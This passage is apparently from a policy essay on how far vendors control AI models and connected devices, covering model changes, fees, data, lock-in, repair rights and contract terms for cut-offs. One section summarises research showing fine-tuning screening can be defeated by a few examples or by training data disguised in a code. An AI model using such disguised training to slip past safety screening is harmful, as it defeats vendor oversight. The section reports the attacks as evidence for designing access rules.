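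In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured unannounced change by giving the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the newer version behaved differently but was not necessarily less capable. For instance, it had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test did not remove them. They were right about capability, but the change would still have broken a company's software if that software ran the answers automatically.

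Users' impressions are weaker evidence than tests like these. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, 22 per cent of discussions about models mentioned personality drift within the same version. Hosted models choose their words partly at random, so some of this drift may be ordinary variation. After GPT-4o's removal, users called its successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models and concluded that empathy had not changed.

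Version changes also make research hard to repeat. Until OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026, the API name chatgpt-4o-latest gave developers whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the ChatGPT version's improvements to a fixed, dated model, but Wu found that the newest dated version of GPT-4o was still the one from November 2024. Neither the researchers who studied ChatGPT's GPT-4o in mid-2025 nor critics who doubt their results can now rerun the experiments.

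A business has the same problem when it has to show an auditor why its system made a decision last year. Saved prompts and answers help, but the business cannot run new prompts on a retired model.

In return, owners get quick repairs without doing anything, as when OpenAI reversed an update that had made its model too flattering. Vendors could announce changes and still preserve nearly all of this benefit. The exception is urgent security repairs, which vendors should explain afterwards because a detailed notice could help attackers.

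### New fees

For years, people who bought Futurehome's smart-home hub in Norway paid once, and the price included the app and online service. The company went bankrupt, and FHSD Connect bought the platform on 20 May 2025, according to Futurehome's *Terms of Use*. Five weeks later, FHSD Connect introduced an annual fee of 1,188 kroner (about $117), as Techdirt's *Smart Home Device Maker Renders Devices Dumb* reported. The fee has since risen 16 per cent, to 1,380 kroner.

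According to Futurehome's *FAQ Subscription*, the app locks if a household doesn't pay after a four-week trial, and the owner can no longer use it to control devices or set up automatic routines. Lights still work from wired wall switches, and a car starts charging as soon as someone plugs it in, whatever electricity costs at that hour. Owners of the smoke detectors have to check a setting to make sure one alarm will still set off the others.

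*Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control* estimates that there were about 30,000 customers, while a newsletter by Paulus Schoutsen, who founded the rival smart-home software Home Assistant, puts the number at 38,000. In *You don’t own it if they can break it*, Schoutsen objects most to the update that enforced the fee. It disabled functions that ran entirely inside the home and that owners had thought were safe from changes to an online service.

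The new owner has a reasonable argument for charging something. Servers cost money every month, a single payment eventually runs out, and the service might have ended without a fee. Futurehome also says that active use of its energy features saves an average of 280 to 350 kroner a month, more than twice the monthly fee of 115 kroner. But customers had already paid for a product with energy management, so much of that saving was theirs before the fee. Server costs also don't explain why the company locked functions that didn't use its servers.

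A vendor can instead charge the product's next owner. Happiest Baby, which makes a $1,695 connected cot called the Snoo, moved several functions behind a $19.99 monthly subscription in July 2024. Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG explain that earlier buyers kept the functions but could not transfer them to a new owner. Parents need a cot for only a few months and often resell it, so the fee probably lowered its resale price. Peloton charges $95 to activate a second-hand exercise machine.

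API customers also risk higher fees, because a vendor can raise its prices or retire a cheap model and leave only more expensive ones. They can at least stop paying, whereas Futurehome customers had already bought the hardware.

### Exposure of data

Tusikov notes that connected devices may contact the vendor's servers several times a day even when nobody is using them. The vendor's staff, the police and courts may then be able to access the data the devices send.

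Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, stores recordings on its own servers. In 2022 Amazon acknowledged giving police footage 11 times that year without the owner's consent or a warrant, in what it judged to be emergencies. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. In May 2025 a judge hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected but had to keep saving new conversations until late September. The order did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements.

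Owners also benefit when a vendor holds their data. They can recover their recordings after a burglar takes the camera, and an AI vendor that keeps logs can find stolen keys and misuse. But the vendor's copy may disappear if the company closes. Humane permanently deleted all customer data from its servers when it switched off the AI Pin, as Digital Trends' *It's over for Humane's AI Pin* reported. The deletion protected customers' privacy, but anyone who had not saved their data elsewhere lost it.

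Exposure is the hardest of these costs to express in money. Most customers are never harmed by it, but for a law firm or a clinic, one leak could cost more than every other item in this section. These customers should set a limit on what they send to a vendor instead of relying on an average cost.

### The difficulty of leaving

Each of these costs is smaller if the owner can easily switch providers. Tusikov points out that finding and moving to another provider takes time and money, and that the new provider can change its terms in the same way.

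OpenAI's Assistants API shows how convenience can make leaving harder. Introduced in November 2023, it stored each assistant's instructions, files and conversations, so developers did not have to build that storage themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI said it would close the service on 26 August 2026 and told developers to move to its newer Responses and Conversations APIs. It provided a guide but no automatic tool for moving old conversations. Developers had to rewrite their code and copy across any history they wanted to keep.

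A year is ample notice by this industry's standards, and the replacement came from the same company. Even so, every developer that stayed had to pay to migrate. A developer that had kept its conversations in its own database would have had much less to move, and could have taken them to a different vendor.

Open standards help with devices in a similar way. Futurehome's thermostats and switches use common radio standards, so many will work with another company's hub. Belkin closed the online service for its Wemo plugs and switches in January 2026. Schoutsen writes that devices already connected to Home Assistant would keep working, but he believed an owner could not set one up again after a factory reset.

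Customers who accept lock-in usually get a lower price or less work at the start. That can be a sensible trade for a small company that is testing an idea and may not exist in two years, but it is a worse one for a hospital that expects to use the system for a decade.

### Working out what a fallback is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that its AI vendor will cut it off. A cut-off would last 18 days, roughly the length of the June 2026 suspension, and cost $20,000 a day. One cut-off would cost $360,000, so the expected loss is $36,000 a year.

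A fallback costs $25,000 a year and avoids 80 per cent of the loss. It saves an average of $28,800 a year, which leaves $3,800 after its cost. It breaks even when the annual chance of a cut-off is about 8.7 per cent, which is its $25,000 cost divided by the $288,000 it would save in one cut-off.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Expected loss without a fallback | Average saving from the fallback | Saving minus its $25,000 cost |
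|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $18,000 | $14,400 | −$10,600 |
| 10% | $36,000 | $28,800 | $3,800 |
| 20% | $72,000 | $57,600 | $32,600 |

Nobody has good statistics for the chance of losing access, so the company has to guess it from its own position. The chance is higher if the company competes with the vendor, as Windsurf might have done under OpenAI, or is in a country whose relations with the vendor's government are poor. The company can check the other figures more easily, by switching the model off for a day to see what work stops and whether the fallback avoids 80 per cent of the loss.

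The fallback may fail at the same time as the main model, for instance if one government order covers both vendors. If the chance of this is one in four, the fallback avoids only 60 per cent of the loss on average, and the chance of a cut-off has to exceed 11.6 per cent for the fallback to be worth its cost. A fallback that uses open weights or comes from a vendor in another country may therefore be worth a higher price.

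Averages also understate the danger to a small firm. A company with $200,000 in the bank could not survive a loss of $360,000, so it might be sensible to buy the fallback even if the chance of that loss were 5 per cent. A 10 per cent chance each year means about a 41 per cent chance of at least one such loss over five years.

Planned model retirements belong in the budget as a regular expense. GPT-4o lasted 641 days in ChatGPT, by Wu's count. If models last that long and each replacement costs a company $30,000 in testing and rewriting, it will spend about $17,000 a year on replacements.

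### What it costs to run open weights

If the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would escape the vendor's control but take on most of the work the vendor used to do. The figures below are assumptions for one large model, except for the cost of the processors. That figure is the $200,000 minimum that Solaiman and colleagues estimated for Llama 3.1 405B, spread over four years.

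| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Processors | $50,000 |
| Servers, electricity and space | $20,000 |
| Half of one engineer's time | $80,000 |
| Security checks and updates | $15,000 |
| Correcting extra mistakes | $20,000 |
| Total | $185,000 |

The last item before the total assumes the open model is slightly less capable. If the company processes 100,000 documents a year, the open model makes mistakes in one more document per hundred, and each mistake costs $20 to correct, the extra mistakes cost $20,000 a year. This cost would be zero for simple work that both models do equally well, and far larger for work that only the best closed models can do.

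A company that runs its own server can easily underestimate the work of securing it. The company has to install updates, control who can reach the server and watch for misuse by its own staff. A badly maintained server can expose more data than a well-run vendor would.

Even if the company eliminated the whole $36,000 expected loss from a cut-off by running the model itself, it would need to save another $149,000 a year to break even. It could do so if it now spends more than that on API fees, as heavy users often do. A light user would be paying far too much for protection, unless it also needs to keep its data in-house or reproduce old results exactly.

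A company that uses AI lightly can get much of the protection more cheaply. It can download an open model, test it on its own work once or twice a year, and rent a server to run it only when the hosted model stops working. Storing the weights costs very little. The company has to arrange the server in advance, because thousands of other customers may need one on the same day.

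## Deciding what owners may repair and modify

Owners can avoid some of these costs by fixing a product themselves or paying someone other than the vendor to fix it. Many vendors use software locks to prevent this, even on products they have sold outright. Farmers and railway companies have fought these locks for years, and their disputes are useful evidence for an AI developer deciding how far customers may examine, correct and change a model.

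### How software blocks a repair

Modern machines report faults as codes. A mechanic often needs the vendor's software to read a code, test the suspected part and clear the code, so the vendor can decide who does repairs by choosing who gets the software. The vendor can also pair parts, so that the machine won't run with a replacement, even the correct one, until the vendor's software has registered the part to that machine.

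Copyright law protects these locks. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it forbids making or selling tools to do so. Congress passed it in 1998 mainly with films and music in mind, but the software in a tractor is also a copyrighted work, so a farmer who gets around the lock can break the law without copying anything.

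Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, can exempt certain uses from the ban on bypassing locks. The Librarian exempted repairs to cars and tractors in 2015, let owners bring in outside help in 2018, covered most consumer devices in 2021 and added commercial kitchen equipment in 2024. These exemptions do not lift the ban on selling tools for bypassing locks, so although a farmer may lawfully break the lock, few farmers can find or write the software they need to do it.

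### Deere's lock

A large John Deere tractor or combine harvester can contain more than 20 electronic control units, small computers that each run part of the machine. When a mechanic replaces one of these units, or certain sensors and valves connected to it, someone has to download a file of customised code from Deere's server and install it. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), only a program called Full-Function Service ADVISOR could do this, and Deere supplied it only to authorised dealers.

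From 2017, Deere sold owners a weaker version of its repair software, which could not reprogram control units or open Deere's database of known faults and their solutions. When the FTC sued, the first year cost $3,160. The FTC's complaint quotes a Deere employee who expected the price to put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available".

Farmers also had trouble telling which repairs they could finish themselves. The FTC counted 2,958 fault codes, across 14 families of equipment, that only a dealer could resolve. Of these, 185, or about 6 per cent, came with a message telling the owner to call a dealer. With the other codes, a farmer could lose a day of harvest attempting a repair that only a dealer could complete.

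Some faults in the emissions system put a tractor into "limp mode", which leaves it little more than enough power to get out of the field. O'Reilly, who ran a repair campaign for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, describes Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer whose Deere tractor showed a code for such a fault during planting, when he was working up to 22 hours a day.

Raza (2026) reports in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere called the lawsuit baseless and said it could not monopolise repair services that it does not directly provide. The dealers that provide them are separate businesses. In *Deere & Company Responds to Complaint from the U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the company pointed to its record of supporting self-repair and to new tools it was about to launch.

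Deere had also defended its restrictions on environmental, safety and intellectual-property grounds, which the FTC called a pretext. The complaint quotes a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet" against repair laws. But in June 2025 Deere itself asked the Environmental Protection Agency to confirm that owners could temporarily override emission controls. The following February, the EPA (2026) confirmed that the Clean Air Act allows such overrides for repair and that manufacturers cannot cite the act to withhold tools. The EPA kept the emission limits the same and addressed a real risk by allowing overrides only for repair, without leaving every repair to dealers.

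### Estimating what farmers lose

The most quoted estimate of U.S. farmers' losses to downtime and repair restrictions is $3 billion a year. It comes from a 2023 survey of 53 farmers in 14 states by U.S. PIRG's research arm and the National Farmers Union, which both support repair laws. The farmers surveyed lost an average of $3,348 a year, according to FERN, a food and farming news service, and the two groups scaled this up to the whole country. Dividing $3 billion by $3,348 gives about 900,000 farms, roughly half the U.S. total.

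The U.S. PIRG Education Fund also estimates that farmers pay $1.2 billion a year in excess repair costs. The farmers it surveyed said dealers charged an average of $58.90 an hour more than independent mechanics, according to *ONGOING COVERAGE* (2023), a trade-press digest. The survey covered 53 farmers, which is too few to support a national total, and those who had had a bad breakdown were probably more willing to answer.

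Farmers who sued Deere hired an economist, Russell Lamb, to estimate how much they had overpaid. Lamb used a yardstick method, which generally compares the prices people paid with prices in a similar market that the disputed conduct did not affect. *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (Neeley, 2026) reports an estimate of $190 million to $387.3 million for repairs since January 2018. That is roughly $25 million to $50 million a year through August 2025, when Lamb issued his report.

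The higher figure is less than a twentieth of PIRG's $1.2 billion, partly because Lamb counted only Deere's customers and PIRG counted farmers with any make of machine. Lamb's range is still the better guide to overcharging by Deere's dealers, because it is based on the company's records and Deere's lawyers could challenge it. The range leaves out crops lost while a machine stood idle, which may well cost farmers more than the repair bills. It also leaves out the cost of avoiding the software altogether. In a separate survey of 74 farmers, O'Reilly found that 77 per cent had bought older machines to avoid it.

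### The two Deere cases

The farmers began their class action in 2022. In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million and to make repair tools available for ten years, without any finding of wrongdoing. The farmers' lawyers estimate that the payment covers 26 to 53 per cent of the overcharges, compared with the usual 5 to 15 per cent in antitrust settlements. More than 200,000 farmers may share the money. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* puts the average payment at about $395 after legal fees, and quotes a campaigner who says this would not pay for one dealer visit.

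Wilson, the farmer with the tractor in limp mode, had been a lead plaintiff but now opposes the deal as inadequate. Judge Iain Johnston gave it amended preliminary approval in August. Farmers had until 4 December 2026 to object and have until 31 December to file claims, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). The judge will hold a hearing on 19 January 2027 to consider whether the settlement is fair.

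The FTC filed its own suit against Deere in January 2025, and five states joined it. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against filing because settlement talks were under way. As chairman, he announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. Deere pays the states $1 million for their costs and pays farmers nothing. For ten years, it must also give owners and independent shops the same repair resources as its dealers. According to the FTC, these include the ability to clear fault codes, pair new parts and restart a machine that is in limp mode.

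The agreed text, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), addresses several ways Deere could comply only on paper. Deere must set prices on "fair and reasonable terms", taking into account what dealers pay and what farmers can afford. Dealers may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. Deere must offer any new repair tool to owners once more than half of its dealer locations have it. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that a tool used this widely is no longer an experiment. Deere could still avoid offering owners a useful tool by keeping it just below that threshold. Another gap is that a supplier of some of Deere's engines must approve certain functions before Deere can offer them for those engines.

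The order takes full legal effect when Judge Johnston signs it, but Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July 2026. Deere's last deadline for existing tools, including the ability to reprogram a machine offline, is 31 December 2026. Deere also faces a newer suit over construction equipment, which a Chicago landscaping contractor filed in spring 2026, according to Farm Policy News.

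Farmers have won a right to repair their tractors, but neither settlement lets them modify the software. The order covers work that returns a machine to "factory specifications", and even dealers can only install Deere's code, not read or change it.

### Stolen tractors in Ukraine

The same kind of lock can protect an owner. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, while the dealership tracked the machines by satellite. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source said the thieves were looking for a way around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

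The writer Cory Doctorow replied in *About Those Kill-Switched Ukrainian Tractors* (2022) that anyone who gained control of this mechanism could do the same to farmers anywhere. A vendor can also deter theft without blocking repairs. Deere's settlement requires the company to let owners and independent shops reset electronic locks and immobilisers for repair. The reset tool first checks that the user has authority over that machine, and Deere may require an independent shop to get the owner's consent. A thief who has the tractor but not the owner's account should fail that check.

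### Trains that would not start

In 2022 several Impuls trains belonging to Lower Silesian Railways, a Polish regional operator, would not move after an overhaul. The manufacturer, Newag, had lost the maintenance contract to SPS, an independent workshop. SPS had followed the manual and could find no fault, so it hired three engineers from Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking group.

The engineers, Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz, published their findings in December 2023. They had copied the code from the trains' computers and worked out what it did. Some versions contained the map coordinates of competing workshops and disabled a train after it had stood at one of them for about ten days. Others locked a train after someone replaced a part with one that had a different serial number. Pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab released one of the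 locks.

Newag denied putting any such function into its software. It called the accusation a smear that served a competitor, and suggested that hackers had tampered with the trains. The engineers replied that they had read the code without altering it, and had found similar conditions in other operators' trains. Newag sued them and SPS for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and hearings began in Warsaw in August 2024. By the end of that year, no court had decided who wrote the locking code.

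The engineers' account is detailed, and tampering at one workshop would not easily explain the pattern across several operators. But the denial can't be dismissed until a court or an independent examiner tests both versions. Whoever is right, the operator had to let outsiders read the code to learn why its trains had stopped.

European law is more favourable to such work than section 1201. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (turn it back into a form that people can read) to correct errors that affect how it works, including by disabling a function. The buyer must still follow any contract terms about correcting errors, so a vendor can narrow this right in advance.

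### What repair laws require

Colorado passed the first US state law on repairing farm equipment in 2023. By the end of 2025, New York, Minnesota, California, Oregon, Colorado, Washington and Texas had all passed laws on repairing electronics. The Texas law took effect in September 2026. These laws generally require makers to offer owners and independent shops the same parts, tools and manuals that authorised repairers get, but let makers keep trade secrets. The table compares four of these laws with the EU directive.

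| Law and start date | Covers | What it adds | Some exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, December 2023 | Consumer electronics | Free or low-cost manuals | Vehicles, home appliances, medical devices, farm equipment |
| Colorado, January 2024 | Farm equipment | Access to embedded software | Changes that defeat safety or emission controls |
| California, July 2024 | Electronics and appliances costing $50 or more | Supply for three or seven years after production ends, depending on price | Games consoles, alarm systems |
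| Oregon, January 2025 | Consumer electronics | A ban on pairing that blocks or degrades a working replacement part | Games consoles, medical devices, vehicles, farm equipment |
| EU directive, 31 July 2026 | Listed goods such as washing machines, fridges, phones and e-bikes | The maker itself must offer repairs at a reasonable price | Goods not on the list; business buyers |

Minnesota joined the FTC's suit against Deere but exempts farm equipment from its own repair law. Lawmakers often win support for repair bills by exempting the industries that oppose them most, so buyers need to read a law's exemptions, not just its title, to know what it covers.

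The EU directive also bars makers of the listed goods from using contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair, unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it, including the protection of intellectual property. A vendor could try to justify many software locks this way, and courts have not yet settled how broad the exception is.

All these laws cover physical products that contain software. They give a company that rents access to an AI model no right to see or change the model, and the vendor would probably claim the weights as a trade secret anyway.

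### What it means to repair a model

Deere's settlement can separate repair from modification, but most repairs to an AI model are modifications. A model's weights do not wear out, and when it gives a bad answer it is usually working as the vendor built it, so restoring factory specifications would not fix it.

Take the hospital whose triage model rates some heart attacks as minor when the patient has diabetes. It might want to do five things.

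It could inspect the model by running old cases through it and comparing the answers with what happened to the patients. This needs only ordinary access and permission to test. To find out why the model makes the mistake, an engineer would want the weights and some knowledge of the training data, and even then might not find a clear cause.

The hospital could correct the errors from outside the model. For example, it could add a rule to its own software that sends every patient with diabetes and chest pain straight to a doctor, whatever the model outputs. This does not require the vendor's help. For an urgent fault, such a rule is often the best repair because staff can understand it and test it in an afternoon.

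The hospital could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on corrected examples. A common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter beside them. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights holds almost 17 million numbers. Its adapter can be two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, whose product is a correction for the whole layer. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter is useless without the base model, so the hospital could own its adapter while the vendor keeps the weights.

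Fine-tuning can also damage something that worked, so anyone who retrains a model has to retest all of it. A mechanic who replaces a valve rarely has to retest the whole tractor. Suppose the hospital tests the model on 2,000 past cases, of which 200 involve diabetes. Before the repair, the model misjudges 20 of the diabetic patients and 18 of the others. Afterwards it misjudges 4 diabetic patients and 45 others. The repair has removed most of the errors it was meant to fix, but total errors have risen from 38 to 49.

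A customer could go back to an old version or refuse a new one, but a customer who uses the model through an API could do so only while the vendor keeps that version running. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise that customers could keep using them.

Finally, the owner could hire a specialist to do any of this. Vendors' terms commonly forbid reverse engineering, and a vendor can close the account of someone who tests its model in ways it objects to. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a section 1201 exemption for researchers who wanted to test AI models for bias and similar faults. The Copyright Office reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption is most useful to people who already have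 a copy of the model.

That could include customers who run closed weights on their own servers. The vendor's software package is a copyrighted work even if the weights are not, and its encryption is probably a technical measure that section 1201 protects. Technicians who broke the encryption to fix the triage model would take a legal risk, since no current exemption clearly covers them.

### Where the comparison with tractors fails

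A badly modified tractor endangers its driver and people nearby, and may pollute the air. People can copy a modified model thousands of times in a day, and strangers can use the copies for things the hospital never intended. A developer can therefore accept the case for letting farmers repair their tractors and still refuse to hand over its model's weights.

Copying alone doesn't explain the difference, because tractor software spreads too. Vice's technology site Motherboard reported in 2017 that American farmers were using pirated Deere software from Ukraine. But each copy is useful only to someone with a tractor, and can do no more than a tractor can. A modified model can run on suitable rented processors, and its potential for harm depends on what it can do. Ten thousand copies of a small model that can only sort patients by urgency would endanger few people. A general model that could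 help design a pathogen could endanger many more, because further training can remove its safeguards.

The objection also applies only to repairs that give the owner the weights. An owner can run tests, add a rule, return to an old version or train an adapter on the vendor's servers without receiving them. A vendor that forbids these activities on safety grounds is citing a danger that they mostly do not create. Deere similarly cited emission rules to withhold tools for repairs that those rules allowed.

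### Supervised and tiered access

Several vendors already offer supervised fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the vendor screens them, trains the model on its own servers, tests the result and hosts it. The vendor therefore keeps the same control over the modified version as over any other model it hosts.

The screening is unreliable. In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The next year Danny Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 a code and used it to disguise harmful training examples. The examples passed the checks, and the resulting model followed harmful requests written in the code 99 per cent of the time. Vendor-supervised tuning is therefore riskier than no tuning, but a vendor that discovers such an attack can still shut the model down.

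A vendor can also match the access to the repair and to the person doing it.

| Access | Repairs it allows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, logs and a choice of versions | Finding faults, adding outside rules, going back to an old version | Testers may learn how to evade filters |
| Fine-tuning on the vendor's servers | Correcting repeated errors, adapting to local work | Hidden harmful examples |
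| Vetted engineers who study the weights on secure machines | Looking for causes and hidden functions | Theft or leaks |
| A full copy of the weights | Any repair, with no further permission | Unlimited copying and no recall |

Giving vetted engineers access would be most useful in a dispute like Newag's, where the customer suspects the vendor. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors who can only send prompts miss faults that they could find with access to the weights. To limit leaks, they suggest secure research environments and visits to the vendor's premises. Even with the weights, engineers might miss a well-hidden function, because weights are much harder to read than a train's code.

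Supervised access is open to abuse because the vendor is the supervisor. For years, Deere's farmers had supervised repair from authorised dealers who charged $130 to $200 an hour. An AI vendor that approves only its own consultants could also charge high prices, and could keep out an engineer likely to find something embarrassing. One remedy, suggested by the Deere settlement, is to judge the vendor by the access it already gives its own partners. If a vendor lets a paid consultancy fine-tune a model for a hospital, it has no good safety reason to refuse an independent engineer who has passed the same checks and works on the same secure machines.

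## Writing limits into contracts and law

A vendor's promise to limit its control over a system protects the owner only if someone can enforce it. Software companies and their customers fought over such control well before anyone sold AI models. In October 1990, the cosmetics manufacturer Revlon complained that inventory software installed by Logisticon, a small Californian company, did not work. Revlon said it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and stopped paying. A week later, early on 16 October, Logisticon disabled the software over a telephone line.

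Logisticon turned off Revlon's software for three days. Two of Revlon's distribution centres, in Arizona and New Jersey, shut during that time, and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home. The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) quotes a fax in which Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, said he was using "the only leverage available" and could restore the systems within hours of an agreement on payment. Revlon sued, calling the shutdown extortion, while Logisticon called it repossession.

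Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the disputed bill at $180,000 and reported Revlon's claim that up to $60 million of goods could not leave its warehouses. Gitter's *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (1993) gives a lower figure of $20 million in delayed deliveries, which is still more than 100 times the bill. The two companies settled out of court on undisclosed terms, so no judge decided whether Logisticon had acted lawfully.

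Gitter's article explains why the existing law on self-help, which means enforcing a right without going to court, was a poor fit for software. American commercial law allowed a lender to take back goods from a defaulting borrower as long as nobody breached the peace, a condition meant to prevent fights. A vendor that disables software by telephone doesn't confront the customer in person, so the condition gave customers almost no protection. In 1991 a federal court in Minnesota sided with a vendor that had remotely deactivated a system leased to two farm-equipment dealers, because the dealers had stopped paying and their contract authorised the vendor's access.

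The traditional rules also did not let a borrower recover earnings lost through a repossession, on the theory that the borrower had caused the loss by defaulting. That theory is much less convincing when the customer has stopped paying because the product is faulty.

### The limits in UCITA

In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for American states to adopt, approved the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). It allowed electronic self-help, meaning remote disabling after a vendor cancels a licence, but only under strict conditions. Virginia's version, in the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, bans it completely for mass-market software. For other software:

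1. The customer must agree to the self-help term separately. Accepting the whole licence is not enough.
2. The vendor must send a notice to a person the customer has named, describing the alleged breach and giving a contact for discussing it, and then wait 45 days.
3. The vendor may not disable the software if it has reason to know that this will seriously harm public health or safety, or do grave harm to the public interest that substantially affects outsiders.
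4. A court must promptly consider a request to stop the vendor.
5. A customer can recover direct losses from a wrongful shutdown. It can also recover lost business, even if the licence excludes this, if the vendor gave no proper notice, had reason to expect public harm, or heard from the customer during the notice period what the damage would be.

The Code of Virginia also forbids vendors from using automatic restraints, such as a timer hidden in the program, to enforce remedies for a breach.

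The model act required only 15 days' notice, as Wiggin and Dana's *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* explains. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, argued that this was too short to get the notice to the right lawyer, prepare a case and obtain a ruling. The dates in Revlon's dispute with Logisticon support this objection. If Logisticon had sent a notice on 16 October instead of disabling the software, a 15-day period would have ended on 31 October, before the court hearing set for 15 November. A 45-day period would have ended on 30 November, after the hearing.

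These protections mostly cover software on the customer's own machines. UCITA treats a contract for electronic access to someone else's system as an access contract, and the Code of Virginia's *Remedies* (2000) lets a party cancel that access without notice after a serious breach or whenever the agreement allows. Most customers who use an AI model through an API would probably have this kind of contract. UCITA would protect them very little, although they depend on the vendor more than Revlon did.

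Wiggin and Dana's *E-commerce* (2003) reports that only Virginia and Maryland had adopted the act, while Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia had passed laws to keep it from applying to their residents. In 2002 the commissioners narrowed the right to disable software and made clear that a customer could criticise a vendor without losing its licence. Opponents told the Associated Press that a vendor could still disable software for "perceived misuse" after reasonable notice (Government Technology, *Group OKs Changes for Internet Commerce*). The commissioners withdrew their support for the act on 31 July 2003, citing political opposition and a lack of acceptance (Law Journal Newsletters, *Develoments of Note*, 2003).

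### Terms for a cut-off

A business that rents access to a model therefore has to negotiate for itself the protections that UCITA gave to owners of copies.

The contract should list every ground on which the vendor may suspend or end access, because a general right to stop "for any reason" makes the other terms nearly worthless. The list should cover changes of ownership, since Windsurf, which makes programming software, lost most of its Claude capacity when a competitor of Anthropic seemed about to buy it. Payment disputes should not be a ground for cutting off access. Revlon could have paid the disputed $180,000 into an account held by a neutral third party. With the money secured there, Logisticon would have had no reason to shut the warehouses to get it.

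The notice period should depend on how long the customer needs to switch models. Suppose a hospital needs two weeks to choose a replacement for its triage model, six weeks to test it on past cases, three weeks for its safety committee to approve it, and one week to train the nurses, for a total of 84 days. According to Zava's (2026) technology blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November 2026. The hospital would have been 23 days short even if it had started the day the notice arrived.

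Some dangers require action before the 84-day notice period ends, so the contract needs an emergency exception. If the exception applies whenever the vendor "reasonably believes" there is a risk, the vendor can use it to routinely avoid giving notice. It is safer to define an emergency by the harm, such as a likely injury, a break-in under way or a legal order that takes effect at once. The vendor should have to use the narrowest block that works and give written reasons within, say, 72 hours. If it gives none, access should resume.

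Someone who did not make the first decision should hear the appeal and decide it within a deadline set in days. Anthropic reversed about 11 per cent of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, so an honest customer could realistically be banned by mistake. For large contracts, the parties can name an arbitrator who is available at short notice. Except in an emergency, the service should continue until the appeal ends.

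Continuity terms cover what the customer keeps when access ends: its prompts and records in a usable format, any adapter it paid to train, and enough temporary access to finish work already under way. These terms matter most to a customer that has no replacement ready on the day access ends.

| Ground | Notice | What the vendor may do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed bill | 45 days | Nothing, if the customer has paid the sum into a neutral account |
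| Misuse by one user | None | Block that user or key, not the whole organisation |
| Dangerous fault | None | Disable the affected function, or the model if nothing narrower works |
| Government order | As much as the order allows | Only what the order requires |
| Change in the customer's ownership | Same as for retirement | Nothing |
| Planned retirement | Long enough for the customer to test and move | Keep the old version running |

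A vendor cannot promise to disobey the government. In a case like the Commerce Department's directive of June 2026, the vendor can promise to show the customer the order if the law permits, to ask the government for permission to keep serving customers the order was not aimed at, and to refund the fees for the days without service.

The customer also needs a remedy large enough to influence the vendor. Many software contracts limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees. A customer that pays $5,000 a month could then recover at most $60,000, a sixth of the $360,000 it would lose in an 18-day cut-off at $20,000 a day. A vendor will seldom accept unlimited liability for a cheap service, but it may accept a higher limit for cut-offs that break the agreed procedure, because it can avoid the extra liability by following the procedure.

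Small customers usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Before building on the service, they can still read the suspension clause and check which state's law governs the contract. John McCabe, the commissioners' general counsel, acknowledged in 2002 that a company could choose Virginia's or Maryland's version of UCITA for its software even if neither the company nor its customer was in those states.

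### What the US government asked for

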